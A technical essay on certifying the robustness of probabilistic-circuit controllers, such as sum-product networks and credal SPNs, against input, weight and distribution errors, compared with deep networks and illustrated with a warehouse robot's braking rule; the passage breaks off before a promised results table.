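# Certifying robustness in control: tractable probabilistic models compared with deep networks

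## Tractable circuits, deep networks and what a robustness guarantee says

A probabilistic circuit is a graph of weighted sums and products over simple probability distributions that together represent the joint distribution of many variables. Sum-product networks, or SPNs, are the best-known kind. If the graph meets two structural conditions, one pass through it yields the exact probability of any partial observation, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Deep neural networks generally lack this property. Exact inference might let engineers certify a circuit-based controller for a vehicle, aircraft or medical device in cases where they could not certify a deep network, but it helps a great deal with some guarantees and hardly at all with others.

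In a delivery robot that drives along a warehouse aisle, the body, motors and brakes form the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. The controller is the program that reads the sensors several times a second and sends back a command, either "brake" or "drive on". The command changes the robot's speed, which changes the next sensor readings, and the controller then acts on those readings, in a cycle called the closed loop. A single misread sensor can cause harm beyond one wrong command, because that command also affects later sensor readings.

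A common choice for a learned controller is a deep ReLU network. It passes the vector of sensor readings through a series of layers. Layer k multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of offsets, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero:

aₖ = max(0, Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

The last step is the "rectified linear unit" that gives the network its name. For a fixed pattern of zero and non-zero units the output is a linear function of the input, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and exact verification of such networks is NP-hard. (A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows such an algorithm.)

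Training also ties the network to one task. Peharz (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that a classifier that predicts a label from a set of features estimates only the conditional distribution of the label, and offers no meaningful way to predict some of the features from the rest. As a result, a standard neural network needs a value at every input, whereas a sum-product network can work with partial information (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, *Sum-product networks*, 2020). If the robot's camera fails, the designer of a neural controller must supply a stand-in for the missing image, but a circuit can sum over what the camera might have shown.

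### Sum-product networks, node by node

*Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2011) defines an SPN as a rooted, directed graph without cycles, whose leaves are indicators. The indicator for "X1 = 1" is 1 if the observation agrees with X1 = 1, and 0 otherwise. A product node multiplies the values of its children. A sum node takes a weighted sum of its children's values, with a non-negative weight on each connecting edge. The value of the network is the value at its root. For continuous quantities, such as a distance in metres, density functions such as Gaussians replace the indicators.

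A three-variable network from Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (2020), in *Efficient algorithms for robustness analysis of maximum a posteriori inference*, fits the robot well. Let X0 = 1 mean that an obstacle stands in the aisle, X1 = 1 that the radar returns an echo, and X2 = 1 that the camera flags an object. The root is a sum node with two branches:

| Branch | Weight at the root | P(X1=1) in this branch | P(X2=1) in this branch |
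|---|---|---|---|
| X0 = 1 (obstacle) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| X0 = 0 (aisle clear) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each branch is a product node that multiplies the indicator for its value of X0, a small sum node for X1 and a small sum node for X2. To find the probability that there is an obstacle, the radar echoes and the camera stays silent, one evaluates the network at (1, 1, 0). The second branch vanishes because its indicator is 0, and the first gives

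P(1,1,0) = 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112.

Now suppose that both sensors are silent and nobody knows whether there is an obstacle. The network needs no new machinery for this. One sets both indicators of X0 to 1 and evaluates as before:

P(X1=0, X2=0) = 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.048 + 0.432 = 0.48.

Dividing the first term by the total gives the conditional probability of an obstacle when both sensors are silent, which is 0.048/0.48, or 10%. With three variables, this is easy to calculate directly. With a hundred binary variables, two of them observed, a direct calculation would add 2⁹⁸ terms, while the network would still need only one pass.

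Two conditions on the graph justify the shortcut. Call the set of variables that appear below a node its scope. A network is smooth (Poon and Domingos wrote "complete") if all children of a sum node have the same scope. It is decomposable if the children of a product node have disjoint scopes. In a smooth network a sum node is a mixture of distributions over the same variables, and the marginal of a mixture is the mixture of the marginals:

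Σ_z Σᵢ wᵢNᵢ(y,z) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_z Nᵢ(y,z).

In a decomposable network, a product node multiplies functions of separate variables, so a summation over one variable moves to the factor that contains it and leaves the others unchanged. At a sum node, the summation moves to every child. Applying both rules from the root down takes a single pass that visits each edge once and moves every summation to the leaves, where summing out a variable gives 1.

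Without decomposability or smoothness, summing a circuit in a single pass can give the wrong total. If a product node multiplies two copies of a fair-coin distribution over the same variable, the true total is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, but a pass that sums each factor separately returns 1. If a sum node mixes a child over X1 alone with a child over X1 and X2, the pass counts the smaller child once, although it contributes for each value of X2. Poon and Domingos proved that an incomplete (non-smooth) network undercounts, and that one that violates consistency, a weaker condition than decomposability, overcounts. Smoothness is the less important condition. Friesen and Domingos (2016), in *The Sum-Product Theorem*, showed that decomposability alone allows summation in linear time if the algorithm multiplies each child's total by the number of settings of the variables that child lacks.

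For probabilistic models in general, the same task is #P-hard, as Leland (2025) notes in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and counting solutions is usually much harder than finding one. Circuits keep their advantage only if their leaf functions are easy to integrate, as *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) states. "Linear time" also means linear in the size of the circuit, which for some distributions is exponential in the number of variables.

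### Which structure makes which query cheap

Smoothness and decomposability are enough for marginals and conditionals, but other queries need further properties, such as determinism. A sum node is deterministic if, for any full input, at most one of its children is non-zero; older papers on SPNs call this "selective". The root of the robot's network is deterministic because an obstacle cannot be both present and absent, so one of the two branches is always zero. Determinism depends on the values a network computes, so one cannot simply read it off the graph. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá know of no efficient test for it in an arbitrary network. In practice, designers ensure determinism by branching on a variable, as the robot's network does with X0.

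In a structured-decomposable circuit, all product nodes with the same scope split it in the same way. Two such circuits are compatible if they agree on every split. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) uses this definition of compatibility in work on making trained circuits more robust. Compatibility allows exact comparison of two distributions, for example one learned in the old warehouse and one in the new. For logical circuits, the equivalent of the marginal query is weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all assignments that satisfy a formula. *Moose* (2026) lists smoothness, decomposability and determinism as together sufficient for doing this in linear time.

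The table below sets out the main cases. A MAP query is the search for the most probable joint setting of the unobserved variables.

| Query | Example for the robot | Sufficient structure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | Both sensors silent | Smooth, decomposable | Linear |
| Conditional probability | Obstacle, given two silent sensors | Smooth, decomposable | Linear, two passes |
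| Mean and covariance | Average distance to the next obstacle | Smooth, decomposable | Polynomial |
| Weighted model count | Total weight of the settings that satisfy a safety rule | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Linear |
| MAP query | Most probable full situation, given a radar echo | Decomposable, deterministic | Linear (NP-hard without determinism) |
| MAP query after summing out some variables | Most probable sensor readings, obstacle unknown | Determinism of the original circuit does not suffice | NP-hard |
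| Product of two circuits | Combining two models of the same aisle | Compatible | Polynomial |
| Cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence | Difference between the old and the new warehouse | Compatible, and deterministic where a logarithm is needed | Polynomial |

Terminology in this area is unsettled. París and colleagues reserve the name MAP for the version in which some variables are summed out, and call the search over all unobserved variables the most probable explanation (MPE). Peharz uses MPE in the same way.

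### Why the most probable state is harder than a probability

Max-product, the standard algorithm for a MAP query, replaces every sum with a maximum, evaluates upwards, then traces the winning choices back down to the leaves. In the robot's network with nothing observed, the obstacle branch reaches at most 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168 and the clear branch 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, so the most probable state is (0,0,0), meaning no obstacle, no echo and no camera alarm. This is correct because the root is deterministic. For each complete state, at most one term in its sum is non-zero, so the sum equals its largest term, and the order in which maxima are taken doesn't affect the result.

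Now delete X0 from the model and keep only the two sensors. The network over X1 and X2 is still smooth and decomposable, but both branches can be non-zero at once, so determinism is gone. Let the radar echo. The exact probabilities are

P(X1=1, X2=0) = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22 and P(X1=1, X2=1) = 0.168 + 0.012 = 0.18,

and a silent camera is the more probable reading. Max-product compares single terms and never adds them. It finds 0.168 as the largest, and returns X2 = 1, which is wrong. With one unknown variable a marginal query would settle the matter, but with many unknowns there is no such way out.

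Poon and Domingos's original paper proposed using max-product on decomposable networks to maximize over the visible and hidden variables together. París and colleagues report that one of the algorithms sketched there turned out to be correct only for deterministic networks. MAP inference is itself hard. In *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, Conaty, Mauá and de Campos (2017) proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are easy to check) even when the network is a tree of height two and there is no evidence.

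The proof encodes the independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph such that no two share an edge. Each vertex i gets a binary variable Xᵢ and a product node that forces Xᵢ = 1, forces the variables of all neighbours to 0, and makes every other variable 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The root sums these product nodes, with weights chosen to cancel the factors of 1/2, so that each product node consistent with the input x contributes the same amount, 1/c. The network's value S(x) is then the number of consistent product nodes divided by c, and the vertices of those nodes always form an independent set. For a path of three vertices, 1–2–3, the weights are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The input (1,0,1) gives 2/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, which corresponds to the independent set {1, 3} of size two. An algorithm that could maximise S quickly for all networks could therefore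 solve independent set quickly for all graphs.

Accepting an approximate answer helps little in the worst case. For trees of height two with m internal nodes, Conaty and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor m − 1 of the best probability, but that none can guarantee a factor (m − 1)^ε for any ε below 1, unless P = NP. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for trees of height three can guarantee even the exponential factor 2^(s^ε), where s is the size of the input. Mei, Jiang and Tu (2018), in *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, proved a similar exponential bound more simply and concluded that a practically useful approximation guarantee is almost impossible to find.

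These results describe the worst case, and typical networks are easier. Mei and colleagues also built an exact solver, which handled networks of up to 1,000 variables and 150,000 edges within ten minutes. It searches the possible settings by fixing one variable after another, and it uses marginal probabilities to rule out groups of settings. A group's marginal probability is the sum of the probabilities of its settings, so no single setting in the group can exceed it. If that sum is no greater than the probability of the best setting found so far, the solver can discard the group. The circuit computes the sum in linear time.

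### What a guarantee states

A safety proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, to which Future of Life Institute staff contributed, gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can still fail if an assumption is false, as when the proof supposes dry floors and somebody spills oil. It can also fail if the requirement poorly describes what people want. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies "never hit anything". A later overview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), adds that each type of learning algorithm may need its own treatment in verification.

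A verifier is a program that checks such a conditional. Its certificates are useful only if it is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it decides every case, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which is inconvenient but safe.

"Robustness" covers several different requirements, which a braking rule for the robot helps distinguish. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the probability of an obstacle, given the two sensor readings, exceeds 0.5. In the network above, that probability is 0.93 with both a radar echo and a camera alarm, 0.51 with only the echo, 0.60 with only the alarm, and 0.10 with neither. So the robot brakes whenever at least one sensor gives a signal.

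Input robustness means that the decision f stays the same for every input within a stated distance ε of the given one:

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

If the distance is the number of flipped sensor bits, the decision at (1,1) is robust at ε = 1, because the robot still brakes if either sensor drops out. The decision at (1,0) is not robust, because losing the echo leaves both sensors reading 0 and the robot keeps driving.

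The weights of the network come from data and carry errors of their own. Parameter robustness asks that the decision survive every setting of the weights in a stated range W:

f(x; w′) = f(x; w) for all w′ in W.

If only the root weight varies (the prior probability of an obstacle, set to 0.4 in the network), a robot relying on a radar echo alone stops braking once the weight falls below about 0.391. When both sensors report, it keeps braking until the weight falls to about 0.046. The robot brakes at 0.4 in both cases, but only the decision based on both sensors deserves much trust. Such a range of weights generates a set of distributions, which leads to what statisticians call a credal set, a convex set of distributions used in place of a single one.

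A third requirement concerns a change in the world from which the inputs come. Distributional robustness keeps average performance above a bound τ for every data distribution Q near the reference distribution P:

E_Q[performance] ≥ τ for all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ δ.

Under the reference distribution, the robot decides correctly (it brakes for an obstacle or passes through a clear aisle) with probability 0.352 + 0.432 = 0.784. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the new warehouse differs from the old one by at most δ = 0.05 in total variation, the robot will still decide correctly with probability at least 0.734. This bound applies to the overall share of correct decisions and does not guarantee a correct decision in any particular aisle or at any particular moment.

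Closed-loop safety, finally, is about the plant over time. Write sₜ for the robot's state (position and speed), π for the controller, dₜ for disturbances such as slippery patches, and F for the physics that produces the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(sₜ), dₜ), and sₜ is never unsafe, for all allowed s₀, all allowed d₀, d₁, … and all t.

None of the other guarantees implies a closed-loop guarantee. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and can decelerate at 1 m/s² needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If it first detects an obstacle at 1.5 metres, it will hit the obstacle even if its decision to brake is correct and robust to sensor faults and errors in the weights. A closed-loop proof therefore needs models of both the plant and the controller.

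### Sums and maxima

Each of these formulas contains a "for all", so verifying it means bounding a maximum: the largest drop in the decision margin over all nearby inputs, over all admissible weights or distributions, or over all starting states and sequences of disturbances. A marginal probability, however, is a sum, and a conditional probability is a ratio of two sums. The linear-time result for circuits applies to sums, and the hardness result for MAP shows that it does not automatically extend to maxima.

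Input robustness illustrates the gap. Suppose the robot has a hundred binary sensors instead of two, and we want to know whether any combination of up to ten faults could make it drive on. A smooth and decomposable circuit gives the exact probability of an obstacle for each combination in one pass, but there are about 19 trillion combinations. Exact inference ensures that each probability is correct, but it does not reduce the number of combinations to check. Questions of this kind are often coNP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample, here a set of faults that changes the decision. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá proved that, for circuits without determinism, it is also coNP-complete to decide whether a MAP answer stays the single best one for all admissible weights, which is a question about parameters rather than inputs.

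Some cases are tractable because additional structure lets the maximum pass through the graph as the sum does. Determinism has this effect for MAP queries. Friesen and Domingos give a more general theorem that holds for any pair of operations obeying the usual laws of addition and multiplication. Maximum and product are such a pair, so a decomposable network of maxima and products is easy to maximise. Maximising an SPN is harder because the query applies a maximum to a network that contains sums, which mixes the two operations.

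An engineer can check some guarantees by computing sums. For example, a requirement might be that the probability of an obstacle being present while both sensors are silent stays under 5%. The robot's circuit computes P(X0=1, X1=0, X2=0) = 0.048 with no sampling error, so the requirement holds. A general deep generative model would give only an estimate. But the circuit's result is exact only with respect to the learned distribution, so any errors in that distribution also affect the result.

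Averages can even produce a worst-case guarantee if the controller is changed. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a version that returns its most probable prediction when random noise corrupts the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, with Gaussian noise, the smoothed classifier is constant within a ball around the input, whatever the architecture of the original. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites applications to reinforcement-learning policies and neural network controllers. The certificate depends on an average over the noise, which cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. It has to be estimated by sampling, as *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) explains, so the resulting bounds hold only with high probability. Peharz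 describes decomposable neural networks, which keep the circuit property that variables are separated at product nodes but drop the requirement that the weights be non-negative. Their averages under independent Gaussian noise can be computed exactly, which removes the sampling error from the certificate. The certificate still applies to the smoothed controller and to one decision at a time, so the robot would have to run the smoothed version, and its stopping distance would need a separate proof.

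## Certifying a circuit's decision against errors in its learned weights

The robot's decision to brake on a radar echo alone reverses once the root weight falls from 0.4 to 0.391, and a smaller shift would reverse it if the sensor weights were also wrong. Each of the circuit's ten weights is estimated from a limited number of recordings, so a useful certificate has to cover errors in all of them at once.

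Mauá, Cozman and colleagues introduced a model for this purpose in *Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2017). A credal SPN keeps the graph of an ordinary SPN but lets the weights at each sum node vary within a convex set, provided they still add up to one. Every admissible choice of weights gives an ordinary SPN, so a credal SPN represents a family of circuits with the same structure. A decision is robust if every circuit in the family yields it.

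### Where the ranges come from

The simplest way to build such a family is ε-contamination. It mixes the learned weights of each sum node with an arbitrary distribution that has a share ε of the total, so a weight w can become any w′ with

(1 − ε)w ≤ w′ ≤ (1 − ε)w + ε.

For the robot's circuit and ε = 0.1, this gives the following ranges.

| Probability of | Learned value | Range at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
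| an obstacle | 0.4 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| an echo, given an obstacle | 0.7 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| a camera alarm, given an obstacle | 0.6 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| an echo, given a clear aisle | 0.2 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| a camera alarm, given a clear aisle | 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 |

Contamination applies the same ε everywhere, although nodes deep in a circuit usually learn from fewer examples than the root does. The Imprecise Dirichlet Model takes this into account. If N training examples reach a sum node and Nⱼ of them continue to child j, the weight of that child can lie anywhere in

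Nⱼ/(N + s) ≤ w′ⱼ ≤ (Nⱼ + s)/(N + s).

The number s acts as a count of unseen examples, which might all have gone to child j or all elsewhere. This is equivalent to contaminating the observed share Nⱼ/N with ε = s/(N + s), so the range narrows as data accumulate. In a worked example with 100 tiny images and s = 1, *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of width 1/101 for a weight at the root and 1/20 for a deeper weight that only 19 of the images help to estimate. The counts have a clear meaning in a deterministic circuit, where each complete example follows a single branch at every sum node, but in other circuits an example can belong partly to several children.

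Missing data can also set the ranges. Levray and Belle (2019), in *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks*, learn a credal SPN from records with missing entries. In their example, a variable is true in 242 of 600 records, false in 352 and missing in 6, so the number of records in which it is actually true lies between 242 and 248. Their algorithm carries this uncertainty into the weights by letting an incomplete record belong to more than one cluster. With complete data, the ranges shrink to single numbers however few records there are, so the method covers errors from missing entries but not the sampling error that the Imprecise Dirichlet Model describes.

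### Bounding a probability

To find the lowest probability that any circuit in the family gives to an observation, one evaluates the graph upwards as usual, but at each sum node uses the admissible weights that minimize the node's value. These are easy to find when each weight is restricted to an interval. Each child first gets its lower limit, and the remaining weight then goes to the children with the smallest values first, up to their upper limits.

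Take the case in which both sensors are silent. The obstacle branch has a lowest value of 0.27 × 0.36 = 0.0972, and the clear branch 0.72 × 0.81 = 0.5832. The root then puts as much weight as it can on the smaller of the two:

0.46 × 0.0972 + 0.54 × 0.5832 = 0.360.

The corresponding upper bound is 0.539, and the original circuit gave 0.48. Both bounds are exact, in that some admissible choice of weights attains each one. This is because all weights in a circuit are non-negative, so raising the value of any node can never lower the value of the root. Minimizing every node below the root therefore minimizes the root, and the weights of each sum node can be chosen independently. This remains true if two parents share a sub-circuit, because the sub-circuit's lowest value minimizes both parents. Mauá and colleagues proved that the computation takes polynomial time in every credal SPN.

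Such bounds can show that a requirement met with the learned weights may fail if those weights contain errors. In the robot's circuit, the probability of an undetected obstacle was 0.048, under the 5% limit. At ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.46 × 0.37 × 0.46 = 0.078, which exceeds the limit. The requirement is guaranteed only for ε up to about 0.008.

Conditional probabilities need more care, since the same weights appear in the numerator and the denominator. For an obstacle given two silent sensors, dividing the highest joint probability by the lowest marginal gives 0.078/0.360 = 0.22, but no single choice of weights produces both numbers. The true range is 0.07 to 0.20. To find the lower end, Mattei and colleagues guess a threshold μ and compute the minimum of

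(1 − μ)P(x, e) − μP(not x, e),

where x is the queried state and e the evidence. The minimum is positive exactly if the conditional probability exceeds μ for all admissible weights, and repeated guesses close in on the answer. For a single queried variable this takes polynomial time if the circuit is tree-shaped, with no more than one parent for each internal node. Mauá and colleagues showed that the general problem, with functions of many variables, is NP-hard.

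### Checking a decision

A decision is a choice among alternatives, so what matters is how the best rival compares with it. Let x* be the chosen setting of the unobserved variables and e the evidence. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá call x* robust if it stays the single most probable setting for all admissible weights:

max S_w(x, e)/S_w(x*, e) < 1, over all x ≠ x* and all admissible w.

With an echo and a silent camera, the circuit gives the combination with an obstacle 0.112 and the one with a clear aisle 0.108. The worst case for the obstacle gives the clear branch its upper limits and the obstacle branch its lower limits:

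(0.64 × 0.28 × 0.91)/(0.36 × 0.63 × 0.36) = 2.0.

Some circuit in the family thus assigns a clear aisle twice the probability of an obstacle, so the decision to brake is not robust at ε = 0.1.

The number of rivals to check grows from one with a single hidden variable to more than 10¹⁵ with fifty. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá's algorithm avoids listing them. It applies to circuits that are deterministic and tree-shaped. In these circuits, a complete setting activates a single branch at each sum node, so its probability is the product of the weights along the active edges. The ratio of two settings' probabilities is then one product of weights divided by another, and any weight that occurs in both cancels.

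The algorithm first makes two upward passes. One computes Mᵢ, the highest value that any setting compatible with the evidence can reach at node i when all weights are at their upper limits. The other computes Lᵢ, the lowest value of x* at node i. A third pass then visits only the nodes that x* activates. At a sum node whose active child is k, it computes

U = max over j ≠ k of (w⁺ⱼMⱼ)/(w⁻ₖLₖ),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the upper and lower limits of a weight. The worst ratio V at that node is the larger of U and the worst ratio at child k. At a product node, V is the product of the worst ratios of the children.

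Induction from the leaves upwards shows why this is correct. If x* takes branch k at a sum node and a rival takes a different branch j, the two settings share no weights below that node, because the circuit is a tree. The rival's weights there can therefore go to their upper limits while those of x* go to their lower limits. At the node itself, moving the whole free share to j raises wⱼ to its maximum and leaves wₖ at its minimum. If the rival also takes branch k, wₖ cancels and the ratio is the one already computed for child k. The children of a product node have separate variables and weights, so their worst cases can all occur at once, and the ratios multiply.

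The recursion also compares x* with itself, which always gives a ratio of 1. A result above 1 at the root means the decision is not robust. If the result is exactly 1, the algorithm traces back through the graph to check whether any alternative ties with x*. None does if every U is below 1.

Suppose the camera is silent and the radar reading is missing. The most probable completion is a clear aisle with no echo. At the root, the best rival in the obstacle branch has an echo, and

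U = (0.46 × 0.73 × 0.46)/(0.54 × 0.72 × 0.81) = 0.49.

At the radar node inside the clear branch, U = 0.28/0.72 = 0.39. Both are below 1, so the decision is robust. The second figure also illustrates the cancellation. Comparing the rival's highest probability with the lowest probability of x* would have given 0.52, because that comparison assigns two different values to the root weight and the camera weight, which both settings share. (The worked figures above follow from the definition. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá print 0.27 for the lower bound and 1.2 for the first ratio, which do not follow from the weights in their example, but their verdicts are the same.)

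Each pass takes linear time, so the check takes about as long as finding the decision. Since the ranges widen with ε, a program can also search for the largest ε at which the decision stays robust, called the decision's robustness value. Halving the search interval twenty times determines this value to six decimal places. The robustness values for the robot's four possible readings are as follows.

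| Radar | Camera | Decision | Probability that it is correct | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Alarm | Brake | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Echo | Silent | Brake | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Silent | Alarm | Brake | 0.60 | 0.034 |
| Silent | Silent | Drive on | 0.90 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the decision changes when the root weight has fallen only to 0.398, because the other weights change too. Ranking the first and last rows by robustness gives a different order from ranking them by probability, so the robustness value provides information that the probability alone does not. The rival in the first row, a clear aisle that sets off both sensors, has a low probability because of two small weights, 0.1 and 0.2, and contamination can raise small weights by a large factor.

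Under the Imprecise Dirichlet Model, whether a decision is robust depends on the amount of data. Suppose the engineers learned the weights from 100 recordings and set s = 1. The worst ratio for the echo-only decision is then 1.10, so the decision is not robust. With 1,000 recordings in the same proportions, the circuit is identical, but the worst ratio falls to 0.98 and the decision is robust.

### Where the check becomes hard

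In the coNP-completeness proof for circuits without determinism, membership in coNP is the easy half, because a computer can check a counterexample in one pass. A counterexample is a rival setting together with weights that make it at least as probable as x*. To show hardness, Villanueva Llerena and Mauá start from 3-satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X3".

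The construction, with its weights slightly adjusted so that the totals balance, starts from a setting x* that violates at least one clause. Making all three alternatives in a clause false gives such a setting. Each of the m clauses gets a small circuit that spreads probability evenly over the settings that satisfy it. Seven of the eight settings of a clause's three variables satisfy it, so every such circuit gives its satisfying settings the same value q. A sum node averages these circuits, so a setting that satisfies all clauses gets q, and any other gets at most q(m − 1)/m. Finally, a branch added at the root contains only x*, with just enough weight to lift x* to the value of a fully satisfying setting. The setting x* is then always a most probable setting, and it is the only one exactly when no setting satisfies all the clauses.

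A small example has two clauses, "X1 or X2 or X3" and "not X1 or not X2 or not X3". Let x* be (0,0,0), which violates the first, and let the root weights be 14/15 for the average and 1/15 for the extra branch. Then x* gets 1/15 from each branch, for a total of 2/15. The setting (1,0,0) satisfies both clauses and also gets 14/15 × 1/7 = 2/15. This tie means that x* is not robust and that the clauses are satisfiable. The weights in this construction are fixed, so the problem is hard even without weight errors.

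Certification is difficult because the chosen decision may have many alternatives. If the decision concerns a single class variable, a program can compare the chosen class with each alternative in turn. Mauá and colleagues showed that this check takes polynomial time for a tree-shaped circuit, even without determinism.

Shared sub-circuits cause a different problem, because the recursion can assign two values to the same parameter at once. Suppose the camera's behaviour did not depend on the obstacle, and both branches of the robot's circuit used one camera node, with a probability of silence between 0.45 and 0.55. This probability multiplies both alternatives, so it should cancel in their ratio. But the recursion would use 0.55 for the rival and 0.45 for the chosen setting, which inflates the ratio by a factor of 1.22. A decision with a true worst ratio of 0.9 would then come out at 1.1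 and fail the test.

Villanueva Llerena and Mauá left the complexity of this case open in 2020. Mattei and colleagues offer a partial answer for sentential decision diagrams, which are deterministic circuits built from a logical formula that give zero probability to every setting the formula forbids. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time. A "robust" result is always correct, but a "not robust" result may be a false alarm. The algorithm can flag possible false alarms without adding to its running time by recording whether it used different weights for the same node in different places. Resolving the conflicting weights by brute force takes time exponential in the number of affected nodes.

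| Question, for all admissible weights | Structure beyond smooth and decomposable | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range of a marginal probability | None | Polynomial |
| Range of one variable's conditional probability | Tree | Polynomial |
| Is the choice of one class stable? | Tree | Polynomial |
| Is a joint MAP decision stable? | Tree, deterministic | Linear |
| Is a joint MAP decision stable? | Deterministic, shared sub-circuits | Open in 2020; polynomial for a conservative check |
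| Is a joint MAP decision stable? | No determinism | coNP-complete |

*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) uses the same methods in a related way. It translates Bayesian networks with uncertain parameters into credal circuits.

### Do robust decisions tend to be correct?

The certificate checks whether circuits with similar weights make the same decision, not whether that decision is correct, so a robust decision can still be wrong. Whether robustness values predict errors must therefore be tested empirically, and most experiments in this area do this.

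Mauá and colleagues trained circuits to recognise handwritten digits on half of a set of 700 images, 70 of each digit, and tested them on the other half. The circuits were right 99.31% of the time. The median robustness value was 0.0363 for correct decisions and 0.0029 for wrong ones. The largest value for any wrong decision was 0.0199, so flagging every decision below 0.02 would have caught all the errors and at most half of the correct decisions. A simpler measure, the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best class, hardly separated the two groups, with medians of 0.0909 for correct decisions and 0.0880 for wrong ones. At this accuracy, a test set of 350 images contains only two or three errors, so the figures for wrong decisions come from a small number of cases, even over repeated random splits.

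Later tests on harder tasks gave more mixed results. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá used deterministic circuits to fill in eight or ten missing values in each record of four datasets. When the circuits were trained on all the data, robustness values and the simple probability gap both identified the more accurate completions well, and the gap was slightly better on average. When the circuits were trained on only 1% of the data, the credal methods did better on two of the three datasets that still gave usable results, and contamination did best on the third. This fits the credal methods' purpose, since weight errors are largest when data are scarce.

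Villanueva Llerena and Mauá also trained a circuit only on images of the digit five and had it fill in eight hidden pixels in 30 new fives and 30 other digits. Most of the fives had higher robustness values than the other digits, but the three largest probability gaps were for digits other than five. Lower robustness values on unfamiliar inputs would be valuable for a robot in a new warehouse, but sixty images are weak evidence, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

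The experiments also covered nine datasets in which each item can have several labels, with accuracy measured by the overlap between predicted and true labels. On the Emotions dataset, when half of the predictions were classed as robust under contamination, accuracy was 0.54 for that half and 0.35 for the rest. Splitting the predictions by probability gap instead gave 0.44 and 0.42. The robust predictions were less accurate than the rest on Arts (0.10 against 0.31) and Scene (0.20 against 0.50), and the probability gap also failed on both datasets. Engineers therefore need to validate robustness values on their own task before using them as a warning signal.

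de Wit, de Campos and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data*, extended the measure to continuous variables and applied it to fraud detection in online purchases. There it separated easy cases from hard ones better than the probability of the most probable class did.

### Generative forests

The most recent tests use generative forests, a simpler kind of circuit that turns a random forest into a probability distribution. An ordinary decision tree sends an input through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds a prediction. In the generative version, each split becomes a sum node with two children, and each leaf holds a distribution in which the class and the features are independent. The circuit's root averages the trees' distributions.

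Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, check a predicted class ĉ against a rival c by computing a value V for each node. At a leaf with feature values f₁, …, f_N,

V = (p(ĉ) − p(c)) × p(f₁) × … × p(f_N).

At a split, V is the smallest weighted average of the two children's values that the admissible weights allow. At the root, V is the plain average over the trees. The prediction is robust if and only if V at the root is positive for every rival class. The recursion works because the difference between two class probabilities is a weighted sum over the leaves and, as with the lower bound on a probability, each split can minimise its own value independently.

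Only the lower limit of one weight matters at each split, so the method works with any kind of range for which that limit is known. Detavernier and De Bock use three kinds, each with a size δ.

| Type of range | Lowest value of a weight w | For w = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | For w = 0.9, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | (1 − δ)w | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Total variation | w − δ, or 0 if negative | 0 | 0.80 |
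| Chi-squared divergence | w − √(δw(1 − w)), or 0 if negative | 0.005 | 0.805 |

The three types of range nearly agree on large weights but differ sharply on small ones. A total variation range can reduce the weight of a rare branch to zero, while a contamination range can reduce it by only a tenth. A robustness value is therefore meaningful only for the type of range used to compute it.

The experiments covered 11 public datasets with 323 to 3,000 records, and forests of 25 trees. Detavernier and De Bock rejected the least robust predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. They also ranked predictions by six measures of uncertainty. Three are calculated directly from the predicted class probabilities. The other three use ten further forests, each trained on a fresh random sample of the data. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ten forests' average prediction, and epistemic uncertainty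 is the part due to disagreement among them. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for five of the nine rankings.

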